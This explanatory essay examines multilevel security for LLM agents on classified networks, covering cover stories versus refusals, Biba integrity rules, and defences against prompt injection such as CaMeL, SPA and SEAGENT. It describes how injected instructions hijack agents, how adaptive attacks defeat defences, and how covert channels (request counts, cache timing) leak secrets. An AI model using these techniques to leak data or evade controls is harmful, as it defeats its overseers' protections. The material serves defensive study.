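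A good cover story usually has to contain some true details, and users can sometimes infer the hidden fact from them. In the NSA article's example, an organisation's specialty, Russian, is Confidential, and uncleared users see only "Language". They also see its real phone number, because the entry would be useless without it. An uncleared user can look up that number in the phone book, find the people who share it, and learn from their education records that they all studied Russian. A false number would prevent this, but a user who discovers one wrong detail may start to doubt the others. The article proposes checking whether each true detail in a cover story leads, through other tables, to the hidden fact.

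Users also act on what they read. If the false entry says a ship is taking engine spares to Cyprus, somebody may try to put a container for Cyprus on board.

The alternative policy is to neither confirm nor deny. The US executive order on classification lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that requested records exist when their existence is itself classified. Americans often call this a Glomar response, after the ship in a 1970s dispute over CIA records. It differs from the British "classified" reply, which admits that there is a secret. "Neither confirm nor deny" is useful only if it is also the reply when there is no secret.

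### Four ways an agent could reply

Now suppose an agent has the Secret record for flight 212 in its context window, and the clerk asks what the plane is carrying.

| Reply | What the clerk can infer | What the agent must do if he keeps asking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only when there is a secret: "I can't tell you that" | The cargo is classified | Refuse every question whose answer would narrow down the cargo |
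| Partial truth: "Equipment" | The cargo is some kind of equipment, and perhaps that the agent is being vague for a reason | Remember what it has already told him, and stop before the details add up |
| Cover story: "Medical supplies" | Nothing, unless he finds a contradiction | Keep every later answer consistent with the story, for him and everyone he talks to |
| Uniform refusal: "I don't discuss the cargo of any flight" | Nothing about this flight | Give the same reply for every flight, including those with harmless cargo |

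The first reply is the natural one for an assistant trained to be helpful, but it leaks the most systematically. The clerk can ask about every flight on the schedule and get a complete list of the ones with secret cargo. He can also work out what the cargo is by elimination. If the agent truthfully says that flight 212 is not carrying food or fuel, then refuses to say whether it is carrying munitions, the clerk can infer that it is. The agent therefore has to decide whether to refuse based on the topic of the question, before considering whether the true answer would do any harm.

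Could it hide the secret flights by refusing some harmless questions too? Let $s$ be the share of flights with secret cargo and $r$ the share of harmless flights for which the agent also refuses. If it always refuses for secret ones, the chance that a refusal indicates a secret is

$$P(\text{secret} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,r}$$

With secret cargo on one flight in ten:

| Harmless flights refused | Chance that a refused flight has secret cargo |
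|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| All | 10% |

Only the last policy leaves the clerk's estimate of the chance of a secret at 10%. At 50%, the agent withholds half of its harmless answers, and a refusal still nearly doubles his estimate. The agent also has to make the same choice each time he asks about the same flight. If it chose again each time, a harmless flight would get five refusals in a row only 1 time in 32, so five refusals would raise his estimate from 10% to 78%.

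Partial truth has a similar weakness. If the agent says "tinned food" or "tents" for ordinary flights and "equipment" for secret ones, the vague word reveals which flights are secret, just as a refusal would. To prevent this, the agent has to be equally vague about every flight, which makes it less useful to the clerk. A user can also combine vague answers, as with the unclassified facts that reveal a troop movement. "Equipment", "needs a fire crew" and "loaded by an ordnance unit" are each less specific than "munitions", but together they are nearly as informative.

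A cover story avoids this only while it stays consistent. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) compares refusing, lying and a mixture of the two for users who reason from earlier answers and from what they already know. Lying requires planning ahead. Suppose the clerk first asks whether the plane is carrying munitions or medical supplies, and the agent truthfully says yes. If he then asks about medical supplies, a truthful "no" would reveal the munitions, so the agent has to lie. But if he has already seen the medical supplies in a warehouse, he will recognize the lie and can work out the truth from the first answer. A database can return the same false row every time, but a language model has to make up details when he asks who packed the medicine, whether it needs refrigeration and which hospital is expecting it. No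 official has approved those details, and the model may give different ones to the next person.

A uniform refusal requires no skill at deception from the model, but the replies must be identical in every way the clerk can observe. A model that holds the secret may word its refusal differently from one that does not, and the earlier experiments found that models leak secrets through much subtler choices. It would be safer for the harness to recognise questions about cargo and send a fixed reply before it fetches any Secret record. Recognising them is difficult, because "How many hazardous-goods handlers should I book for flight 212?" is also about the cargo.

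A uniform refusal also blocks legitimate work. If the clerk's job is to book handlers, he can't use the agent to do it, even for a plane full of tents. The policy makes most sense for narrow topics that few uncleared people need to ask about.

### Should a model lie to some of its users?

The argument for letting an agent repeat cover stories is that agencies already use them, sometimes to protect lives, and an agent that refuses could expose them. If the database entry is "medical supplies" and the agent answers "I can't discuss that", it undermines an authorised official's decision. A uniform refusal doesn't help if the agency introduces it on the day of the operation, since people will notice the change.

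Siponen (2002), in *Database Security and the Problem of Polyinstantiation*, made a moral case against polyinstantiation, arguing that it involves lying to users and that security researchers had treated it as a purely technical matter. One of his objections, drawn from Kant, is that people who decide on the basis of false information fed to them by someone else are not really deciding for themselves. Siponen did not condemn every use, and he considered the case of a false record that lures a murderer into a trap. But he thought such systems were at least as likely to hide morally questionable activities.

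This objection applies to any cover story, whether a database or a person tells it. A model that answers questions raises two more problems. First, an official who writes a false row is accountable for one statement, but an official who instructs a model to protect a story authorises lies that nobody has read. Second, the clerk may rely on those lies for his safety. If he asks whether a fire crew should stand by, an answer that keeps to the medical supplies story could get someone killed.

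Developers' published policies also conflict with giving users false answers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it interacts with, even with white lies, though it may decline to share information. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, similarly says that a model should decline to reveal confidential instructions but should not deny that they exist or mislead the user about why it is refusing. That rule covers instructions rather than classified records, but the same reasoning would rule out reporting a false cargo to a user.

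Both policies allow the agent to "neither confirm nor deny", as long as the wording is true. The agent can honestly say "I don't discuss the cargo of any flight", but "I have no information about that flight" is a lie if the Secret record is in its context window. These policies may not govern agents on classified networks. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some models trained for specialised uses, so an agency could ask for a model with different rules.

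Such a model would be harder to trust on other subjects. Once uncleared users know that the assistant lies to people at their level, they have to wonder about every answer, even about leave and payroll. Users with a Secret clearance have much the same problem, because there may be a Top Secret version they can't see. Refusals don't have this effect, because a user who gets one knows the agent has told them nothing. A model trained to deceive one group might also deceive others. An instruction to lie in one deployment would be easier to withdraw than training, but it would still require the model to do what its developer had trained it not to do.

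The objections seem strong enough that a model should not make up or defend cover stories, even where an agency may legitimately use them. The agency can still write the false database row itself.

### An instance with only low data

The simplest way to make that division is to give the clerk an instance of the agent that can read only Unclassified data. The search filter that Özgür and Uygun propose would do this, as long as the model's weights also contain nothing classified above that level.

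When the clerk asks about flight 212, this instance finds either an empty field or whatever an official has put there. If it says that it has no information about the cargo, that is now true. If it says "medical supplies", it is repeating a false record in good faith. The agency, not the model, has deceived the clerk, and a named official chose the exact words. Follow-up questions are also less dangerous. The instance may still invent a detail about refrigeration, but it can't give away the munitions because it has no information about them.

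If the cargo field is empty only for secret flights, the clerk can still list those flights by asking this instance, just as he could by counting refusals. To prevent this, somebody has to enter cover stories in the empty fields or leave the field empty for harmless flights as well. But they can decide this once for each record instead of leaving it to a model during a conversation.

The low instance can't use the secret on the clerk's behalf. An agent that knew about the 18 tonnes of munitions could steer his 10 tonnes to another plane without explaining why, but the low instance will help him book them on flight 212. It also can't warn him to keep a forklift driver who is smoking away from the crates, or notice that his last six questions have all been about flights with secret cargo. Someone with a clearance has to watch for these problems, and any warning they send him has to be approved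 for release like any other message to a lower level.

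## Integrity rules and agents that read untrusted material

An agent that keeps every secret can still do harm if someone feeds it bad information. An agent used for intelligence work has to read public web pages, intercepted messages and captured files, many of them written by people who want to mislead it. It then helps with reports and orders that other people act on. Kenneth Biba of MITRE published rules for this problem in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His best-known policy reverses Bell-LaPadula, so that a program may not read data of lower integrity or write to data of higher integrity.

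### Three policies for one agent

Biba gave every subject and object an integrity level, which measures how far people can rely on it. Two levels are enough for the analyst's agent. Her request has high integrity, and so does the system that issues tasking orders, which tell a drone crew or a listening station what to collect next. The web page and any captured file have low integrity, as does the intercept, because an opponent wrote it, however secret it is. The FIDES example labelled the intercept trusted because it came from the agency's own database, but that doesn't make the message itself reliable.

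Let $i(s)$ be the integrity level of a subject and $i(o)$ that of an object. Three of Biba's policies differ as follows:

| Policy | When $s$ may read $o$ | When $s$ may change $o$ | What reading does to $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | $i(o) \geq i(s)$ | $i(s) \geq i(o)$ | Nothing |
| Low-water mark for subjects | Always | $i(s) \geq i(o)$ | Its level falls to $\min(i(s), i(o))$ |
| Ring | Always | $i(s) \geq i(o)$ | Nothing |

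Under strict integrity, a high agent can't open a captured file, so it can't do the job. The agency could start a second agent at the low level to read the file, but that agent could write only low notes. The first agent couldn't read those notes, so nothing in the file could affect an order.

Under the low-water mark rule, the agent can read the file but then drops to the low level. It can still take notes, but it can no longer issue a tasking order, even if the file contains something worth acting on.

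The ring policy lets the agent read the file and keep its authority. This is reasonable for a payroll program that reads a form from a stranger, because the program rejects anything that isn't a number. A language model doesn't reliably check its input in this way, so an instruction in the file could lead directly to an order.

Biba also let a subject call only programs at or below its own level. Otherwise an agent that had dropped to the low level could ask a high-level agent to issue the order for it.

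LOMAC brought the low-water mark policy to Linux around 2000, so that a program that had read data from the network could no longer change important system files. Windows integrity levels are closer to the ring policy, because they block writing up by default but don't lower a program's level when it reads low-integrity data.

### Prompt injection as an integrity failure

Prompt injection is the failure Biba described. Low-integrity data influences a high-integrity subject, which then uses its authority on behalf of whoever wrote the data. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a defence needs one part to record that the agent has read low-integrity data and another to stop it from taking a high-integrity action afterwards.

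Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. The database then can't mistake the user's text for part of the command. This works because SQL's grammar separates commands from data. English has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

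Models have become better at resisting attacks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that none of 105 standard attacks succeeded against four recent models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, even without a policy. But standard attacks are a weak test. The paper also notes that OpenAI's own automated attack system consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Repeated attempts also help attackers. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

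There is also a general reason why the model can't settle the matter, which *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves. Suppose the agent reads "Photograph the north pier at dawn." In one run the agent's commander wrote this, and in another an opponent planted it in a captured file. If the model receives the same text both times, a fixed rule that uses only this text has to allow both orders or refuse both. The harness therefore has to supply the fact of who wrote the order.

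Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's design, Conflux, permits an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to take that action. This resembles the low-water mark, except that the harness keeps a list of authors instead of a single level. It suits an office where one colleague's report affects another's customer records. If the agent were reading a captured file, the rule would stop it from taking any outside action, because the file's author has no permissions. The proof assumes that the record of authors is accurate, and they have not yet measured how much useful work the rule prevents.

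### What the low-water mark costs

Zhou and colleagues did measure this for a low-water mark. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing short Haskell programs, and an existing security library tracks the labels. Whenever the agent reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. The agent can also hand the reading to a subagent, which returns its result in a sealed variable. This leaves the main agent's level unchanged, much as in FIDES, but the subagent may keep using tools as long as its own lowered label allows.

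Since the standard attacks all failed, the researchers simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent read an injected instruction, they made that instruction its whole task. Each model had 735 attacked runs on the Slack tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, low-water mark | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, low-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
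| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The rule stopped every attack, although the researchers had to correct 29 of the benchmark's scores by hand. This is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate on a model that tends to resist attacks, because the protection didn't depend on the model's resistance. The rule also prevented each model from completing between a third and nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Using newer models did not eliminate these failures, because the policy forbids some legitimate actions.

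### Secrecy and integrity in one lattice

A captured document might be Secret, because the agency doesn't want its owner to know who has it, and still be low-integrity. Each piece of data therefore needs two labels. *SPA* combines them in the way Bell-LaPadula and Biba suggest. When an agent draws on two sources, secrecy rises to the join and integrity falls to the lower of the two:

$$(c_1, i_1) \text{ and } (c_2, i_2) \ \longrightarrow\ (c_1 \oplus c_2,\ \min(i_1, i_2))$$

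Information may flow from a source to a destination only if

$$C(\text{destination}) \geq C(\text{source}) \quad \text{and} \quad I(\text{source}) \geq I(\text{destination})$$

After reading the captured document, the agent may write only to places that are at least as secret and no more trusted:

| Destination | Its label | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press paragraph | Unclassified, high | Fails | Fails |
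| Public web search | Unclassified, low | Fails | Passes |
| Tasking order | Secret, high | Passes | Fails |
| Notes on captured material | Secret, low | Passes | Passes |
| Notes on intercepts | Top Secret, low | Passes | Passes |

The press paragraph fails both tests because it could reveal the document and also repeat an opponent's claims under the government's name. The tasking order is secret enough to pass the first test, but it fails the second because a drone crew has to be able to rely on it.

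With three classification levels and two integrity levels, there are six kinds of place the agent could write to. The number shrinks as it reads:

| What the agent reads next | Its label afterwards | Kinds of place it may still write to |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's request | Unclassified, high | 6 |
| The public web page | Unclassified, low | 3 |
| The captured document | Secret, low | 2 |
| The intercept | Top Secret, low | 1 |

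Reading can only raise an agent's secrecy label and lower its integrity label, so an agent that reads widely ends up able to write only notes that are Top Secret and too low in integrity to rely on.

### CaMeL and plans made in advance

The agent could avoid this if it decided what to do before reading anything untrusted. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) works this way, and resembles the cure for SQL injection in fixing the structure before adding the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it runs:

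1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It stores the results of tool calls in variables, and the privileged model never reads them.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and has to answer in a set form, such as an email address.
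4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, listing the sources it came from and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or refuses the call.

A simplified version of one of their example plans shows what this protects:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
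address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address",
                           messages, EmailAddress)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a fourth line to this plan, but can post a false new address for Bob, and the plan would then send the invitation to the attacker. The policy in the fifth step has to prevent this. Blocking every recipient address taken from channel messages would work, but it would also block Bob's real address.

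Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kinds CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an earlier completion figure of 67%. Results on other models have been less favourable. On the Slack tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies, though ELBA is their own system.

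CaMeL's developers also showed that information can leak around its checks. They built two working side channels, one that uses an indirect dependency between values and one that uses an error triggered by an attacker, and discussed a third that uses timing. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, give the example of a loop that fetches a web page a secret number of times. The requests don't contain the number, but the website's owner can learn it by counting them. Similarly, if an agent looked up a public page for each ship named in an intercept, the website's owner could learn how many ships there were. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting this covert channel by capping such loops or combining the requests into one.

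Having the whole plan in advance also lets software check it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built a system on top of CaMeL that maps every path the program could take, then tests those paths against rules that cover the whole run. One such rule is that a computer may be disconnected from the network only after the incident team approves. An agency could write a similar rule for tasking orders. If a path breaks a rule, the checker describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The map includes some paths that could never happen, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

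Planning in advance suits routine office work better than intelligence work. An analyst who opens a captured notebook doesn't know whether she will find phone numbers, a map or a shopping list, and what she finds determines what she looks up next. A plan can include branches for possibilities its author anticipated, but the agent can't revise the plan in response to something unexpected in the notebook.

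### SPA and the label on a decision

SPA, from August 2026, also plans first, but replaces CaMeL's separate policies for each tool with the combined flow rule above. Its planner writes a list of steps in a small language with only six kinds of step, so a checker can trace every label through the plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, SPA stops instead of asking the planner to try again, because its designers worry that a planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

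The checker also labels decisions. Consider this plan:

```
status = ask_quarantined("Is the port open?", captured_file)
if status == "closed":
    issue_tasking_order("Photograph the port")
```

The captured file determines whether the order goes out, but the order's wording comes from the trusted plan, so a check on the text alone would allow it. SPA rejects the plan because it gives everything inside the branch the condition's label, which is Secret and low integrity.

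An agent that works over several days can also store low-integrity data and use it later. SPA saves each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description, such as "invoice details from Monday". The interpreter fetches the contents, with their original labels, when a step needs them. In tests on a version of AgentDojo in which tasks build on earlier ones, later plans found and retrieved the stored item 89.9% of the time when it existed and the label checks were on.

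Under one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, SPA reduced the attack's success rate to zero on single tasks and 0.2% on linked ones. The checks also lowered the share of tasks completed without attacks, from 53.0% to 29.0% on single tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on linked ones. The designers attribute the drop mainly to the integrity rule, since many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside information. An intelligence agency would probably see a larger drop, because most of its work is acting on such information.

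### Rules for particular paths

A less restrictive approach forbids only the dangerous combinations. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026) presents its system, SEAGENT, as a form of mandatory access control, in which administrators set rules that neither users nor programs can override. Bell-LaPadula and Biba are also mandatory in this sense. Administrators give every agent, tool and database a fixed set of security attributes. As the agents work, SEAGENT graphs the flow of information among these components and checks each path against its policies. Depending on the policy, SEAGENT can allow an action, block it or ask the user.

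Because the graph covers several agents, SEAGENT can catch the confused deputy problem, in which an agent with few permissions gets one with more to act for it. Biba's limit on calling other programs was meant to prevent this. Checking only the second agent would not reveal the problem, since that agent is allowed to take the action.

In tests, no benchmark attack succeeded against SEAGENT, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. This looks much better than SPA's results, but the researchers measured attacks on one pair of benchmarks and usefulness on another, so the figures don't show how much the protection reduces task completion on the benchmarks used for the attacks. SPA's rule also applies to every flow, including ones nobody anticipated, while SEAGENT's protection depends on whether someone has written a policy for the path an attacker chooses.

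### Testing a defence against an informed attacker

Most of these results come from attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because it has already misled the field once. Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences that rely on training the model or filtering its input. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

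In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried the same thing on Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against fixed rules. A language model writes and updates those rules, so it is the natural part to attack. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, working on banking, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo. The researchers compared three conditions and ran the whole experiment three times:

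| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack designed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The informed attack did no better than the standard one, which is only slightly encouraging. The researchers tried one kind of attack, written by hand, and suspect that adapting it to Progent made it less persuasive to the agent. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so only the other two settings tested Progent. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this type, and describe the results as preliminary. They have not tried an attack that stays entirely within the rules, which is probably the kind a capable intelligence service would look for.

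### Who may vouch for captured material

Endorsement is an authorised decision to treat low-integrity data as more trustworthy, which raises its integrity level. It is an exception to Biba's rules, as downgrading is to Bell-LaPadula's. Without it, no captured file could lead to an order, and there would be little point in capturing files.

The file may have influenced the agent that read it, so that agent should not make this decision. Passing the text through another language model doesn't help, because in SPA and FIDES a summary keeps the low integrity of its source. That leaves the decision to people or to ordinary programs that someone has examined.

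In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson built a rival to Biba's approach around such programs. They drew on business accounting, where integrity levels matter less than procedure. A clerk can change the ledger only by running certified transactions that keep the books balanced, and the person who orders goods may not also approve the payment. An agency could certify a program that takes coordinates from a captured map, checks their format, compares them with satellite images and records the position as high-integrity only if they match. The captured map must not determine which certified program runs on it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt raise this condition when they ask how their own rule might safely be relaxed.

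Most captured material needs a person's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. The untrusted email has to cause an action, and the usual solution is to ask the user to approve it. But users may tire of approving actions, and an attacker can try to deceive them too. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in the field is working out which tasks of this kind can be secured.

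An endorsement does the least harm when it covers one fact for one purpose. Endorsing a whole captured file also gives high integrity to any instruction hidden in it. If an official instead endorses only the statement that a fuel depot is at certain coordinates, the harness can pass the coordinates to the tasking system and keep the rest of the file at low integrity.

Endorsing a fact doesn't make it less secret. The depot's position is now Secret and high-integrity, so it may appear in the tasking order but not in the press paragraph. If an official downgraded it to Unclassified without anyone endorsing it, the press office still couldn't use it, because the government would be publishing an opponent's claim as its own. The press paragraph needs both decisions, which require different knowledge. The executive order on classification names the officials who may downgrade information, but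 it doesn't cover whether a captured file is true.

### False facts without instructions

In 1943, British intelligence left a body off the coast of Spain carrying forged letters, which suggested that the Allies would invade Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. German intelligence obtained copies, believed them and sent reinforcements to the wrong places. The letters contained no instructions to the Germans, so a defence against injected instructions would not have caught them.

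An agent could be misled in the same way while following its plan. *SPA* describes an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. Even if the defence neutralises an instruction hidden in the invoice, the bank account on it may belong to the attacker. Label checks can block that payment, because the account number is low-integrity and the payment tool requires higher integrity. But the checks can't tell whether the number is correct, so if a person endorses it without checking, the money would still go to the attacker.

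When an agent produces text for a person to read, there may be no tool call to block. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers exclude misleading summaries from what it protects against. Tallam and Miller add that a summary can carry an injected instruction to the reader, who may follow it. They suggest screening the output for such instructions, which might catch a line telling the reader to forward a file but not a forged letter about Greece.

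The harness can keep the low-integrity label on the summary and show it to the reader. The analyst has to be allowed to read low-integrity text to do her job, but her screen should make clear that "the port will close on Friday" is a claim in a captured file. The label also has to stay attached when someone copies the claim, because a claim that appears in a briefing without its source looks like the agency's own finding.

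Labels also can't represent corroboration. If ten sources are low, Biba's rule gives a report based on all ten the level

$$\min(\text{low}, \text{low}, \dots, \text{low}) = \text{low}$$

even if they are independent and agree on every detail. Analysts treat agreement between independent sources as evidence, and NATO intelligence staffs grade a report separately for the reliability of its source, from A to F, and the credibility of its content, from 1 to 6. An agent could help by finding the other reports and tracing where each one got its information. Whoever endorses the claim still has to judge whether the ten sources are really independent, since an opponent who can plant one letter may also have written the web pages that confirm it.

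## Why multilevel secure systems were hard to build and use

Label checks are only as reliable as the software that performs them, so an agency needs evidence that a harness works before putting secrets into it. The US government had the same problem with operating systems in the 1980s. It published a standard, evaluated products against it, and hoped vendors would aim for its highest rating. Few products achieved it, and hardly any of those lasted. The people involved disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different predictions for agents.

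### The Orange Book

In 1972, the panel behind James Anderson's planning study argued that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because people with different clearances could not safely share a computer, and it proposed an $8 million research programme (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a typical need at the Military Airlift Command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo service but occasionally had to classify a mission. The command wanted to handle both kinds of mission on a computer that uncleared staff also used.

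The Air Force at first expected contractors to build such machines to order. In the late 1970s, the Defense Department decided instead to publish criteria and let commercial vendors build products to meet them. It set up a computer security centre at NSA in 1981. In August 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. A 1985 revision became a standard for the whole department.

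A vendor submitted a product, and evaluators from the government and its research contractors examined it free of charge. The centre then published the product's class in a list, so a purchasing officer could ask for a B2 system without comparing designs. Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the class names were modelled on bond ratings. The four divisions ran from D up to A, and each class added to the requirements of the one below. The last column of the table gives Lipner's counts, which include repeat evaluations of some products.

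| Class | Main requirements | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; the product failed to meet any higher class | Not counted |
| C1 | Users log in and control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also logs what each individual does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels and mandatory rules on a defined set of files and programs | 28 |
| B2 | The rules cover everything a program can see outside the trusted core, including covert channels | 6 |
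| B3 | The trusted core meets the requirements for a reference monitor | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design and a proof that it fits the security policy | 4 |

The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels" because they expected vendors to move quickly to B2, where the hard work began. An early draft of B2 covered the full-disk channel by applying the flow rules even to the number of free disk pages and the "out of space" error. For B3, the vendor also had to separate security code from everything else in the trusted core. A1 added proofs about the design, along with controls to prevent tampering with the software during delivery. A planned class A2, which would have required a proof of the program code itself, was dropped because nobody could yet produce one.

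Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and even highly rated systems were limited in the range of data they could hold. According to *Multilevel Security*, a B3 system could generally hold Unclassified to Secret data or Confidential to Top Secret data, but no system was allowed to process Unclassified and Top Secret data together. The analyst's agent reads a Top Secret intercept and writes directly to a press office with no clearance, so the rules would not have allowed it at any rating.

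### Multics and its labels for every customer

Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began designing in the mid-1960s and Honeywell later sold. Its designers expected people with conflicting interests to share one machine, so security was a goal from the beginning. A Pentagon computing centre wanted to use Multics to let programmers with Secret clearances write models and analysts run them on Top Secret data, which only a multilevel system would allow.

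When the Air Force offered to fund security work on Multics, Honeywell declined, saying the system was already secure enough. Karger and Schell recount in *Thirty Years Later* that they changed Honeywell's mind by breaking into Multics. They also planted a back door in the development copy at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. The Air Force published a report in 1974 that hinted at the back door, but nobody found it for about another year.

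Honeywell added labels and mandatory access controls based on the Bell-LaPadula model to Multics, and shipped them to every customer, including those with no classified data. Other vendors later sold such controls as an expensive option. Karger and Schell think this difference explains why Multics applications worked with labels and other systems' applications often did not. Multics developers had to make their programs work with the controls because every customer had them, while developers on other systems often did not know the option existed.

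Multics earned a B2 security rating in 1985. The Air Force had hoped to go further and rebuild it around a security kernel, a small core containing the reference monitor, but stopped the work in August 1976. Karger and Schell say the project was inexpensive, going well, and supported by users in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Lipner adds that some senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and that they never fully funded the project. Multics remained in use until 2000, but its hardware was less popular than IBM's or DEC's cheaper machines, and Unix was easier to use.

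### DEC's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built its VAX security kernel as a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran at a single security label and contained DEC's ordinary VMS or Ultrix operating system, so existing applications ran as before. Only the monitor had to meet the A1 requirements.

The kernel worked, and Paul Karger and colleagues reported in a 1991 retrospective that it was fast enough for them to do much of its development in virtual machines running on it. They also made the virtual machines' clocks slightly irregular so that programs at different labels could not easily use precise timing to signal each other.

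DEC cancelled the VAX/SVS kernel in 1990, before selling it, because the market was too small. Lipner, who had led the project, later wrote *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* with Jaeger and Zurko (2012). The paper draws lessons from the project for newer virtual machine systems about access control, verification and keeping the trusted code small.

This case counts against the view that such systems were too hard to build, though it isn't conclusive because the kernel never completed its evaluation. Schaefer describes how a similar monitor for IBM mainframes, KVM/370, would have met the A1 requirements for design and proof but received a D. Its kernel could distinguish virtual machines but not the users inside them, so it failed requirements that started at C1 and C2.

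### BLACKER and Schell's "mere mortals"

BLACKER was a series of encryption devices for networks that carried traffic at several classification levels. Earlier devices used separate processors for readable text and encrypted text. BLACKER coordinated the two sides, which made it more flexible but required strong evidence that readable text could not leak out through the encrypted side. It entered service in 1989 and was still the only communications security device with an A1 rating in 1994.

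According to *Multilevel Security*, the main lesson of BLACKER was that administrative traffic is hard to fit into classification levels. The same problem will arise in an agent harness, since error reports, usage counts and logs all go to administrators, some of whom may have lower clearances than the agent's user. BLACKER was also not widely used, and its successor reached only B2.

In slides for a panel (Schell, 2014, *The Multicians*), Schell used BLACKER as evidence that "mere mortals" can engineer highly secure systems. His other examples were an Oracle database, a system for multilevel access in the Pentagon and a British guard. He also claimed that A1 systems had needed no security patches in years of use. Schell helped create both the security kernel and the Orange Book, and his company sells such a kernel, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, his examples are real, and they show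 that more than a few exceptional people could do this work.

Most of these systems did a narrow job, though. BLACKER encrypted traffic and the guard checked messages. SCOMP, the first system to get an A1 rating, ran military mail guards. An agent's release tool is about as narrow, so Schell's claim probably holds for it. An office assistant that can read and write anything is much closer to the general-purpose systems that struggled.

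### Covert channels and unavoidable exceptions

Some of the difficulty was technical and could not have been removed by money alone. Schaefer explains that every multilevel system contained processes that allocated shared resources such as processor time. Researchers found that programs could always use these processes to signal to a lower level, even when the processes worked as specified. A scheduler that considered all levels was therefore a covert channel, but considering only one level at a time was inefficient. This was one reason the field began calling its systems "trusted" instead of "secure".

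*Multilevel Security* reports that developers could not consistently limit a covert channel on an ordinary time-sharing system to less than about one bit per second. At that rate, a program could leak a 30-bit secret in half a minute, or 10,800 8-bit characters in a day, which is enough for a fairly long report.

Agents bring back the problem of leaks through shared hardware, because agencies will want users at several levels to share expensive processors. A server can save its work on recent text and answer faster when a new prompt starts with the same text. If all levels share that saved work, a low user could time the answers to test whether somebody at a higher level had recently used a particular document. Separate storage for each level would prevent this but make some answers slower. The model's choice of wording is probably a larger channel for leaks than timing.

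Lipner notes that trusted subjects, the exceptions that no usable system could avoid, weakened the guarantee the Bell-LaPadula model was supposed to give. On Multics, a Top Secret analyst could do a lot of useful work without writing to a lower level. An agent that has read a Top Secret source needs an exception for every message to a lower level, so this problem is worse for agents than it was for the systems of the 1980s.

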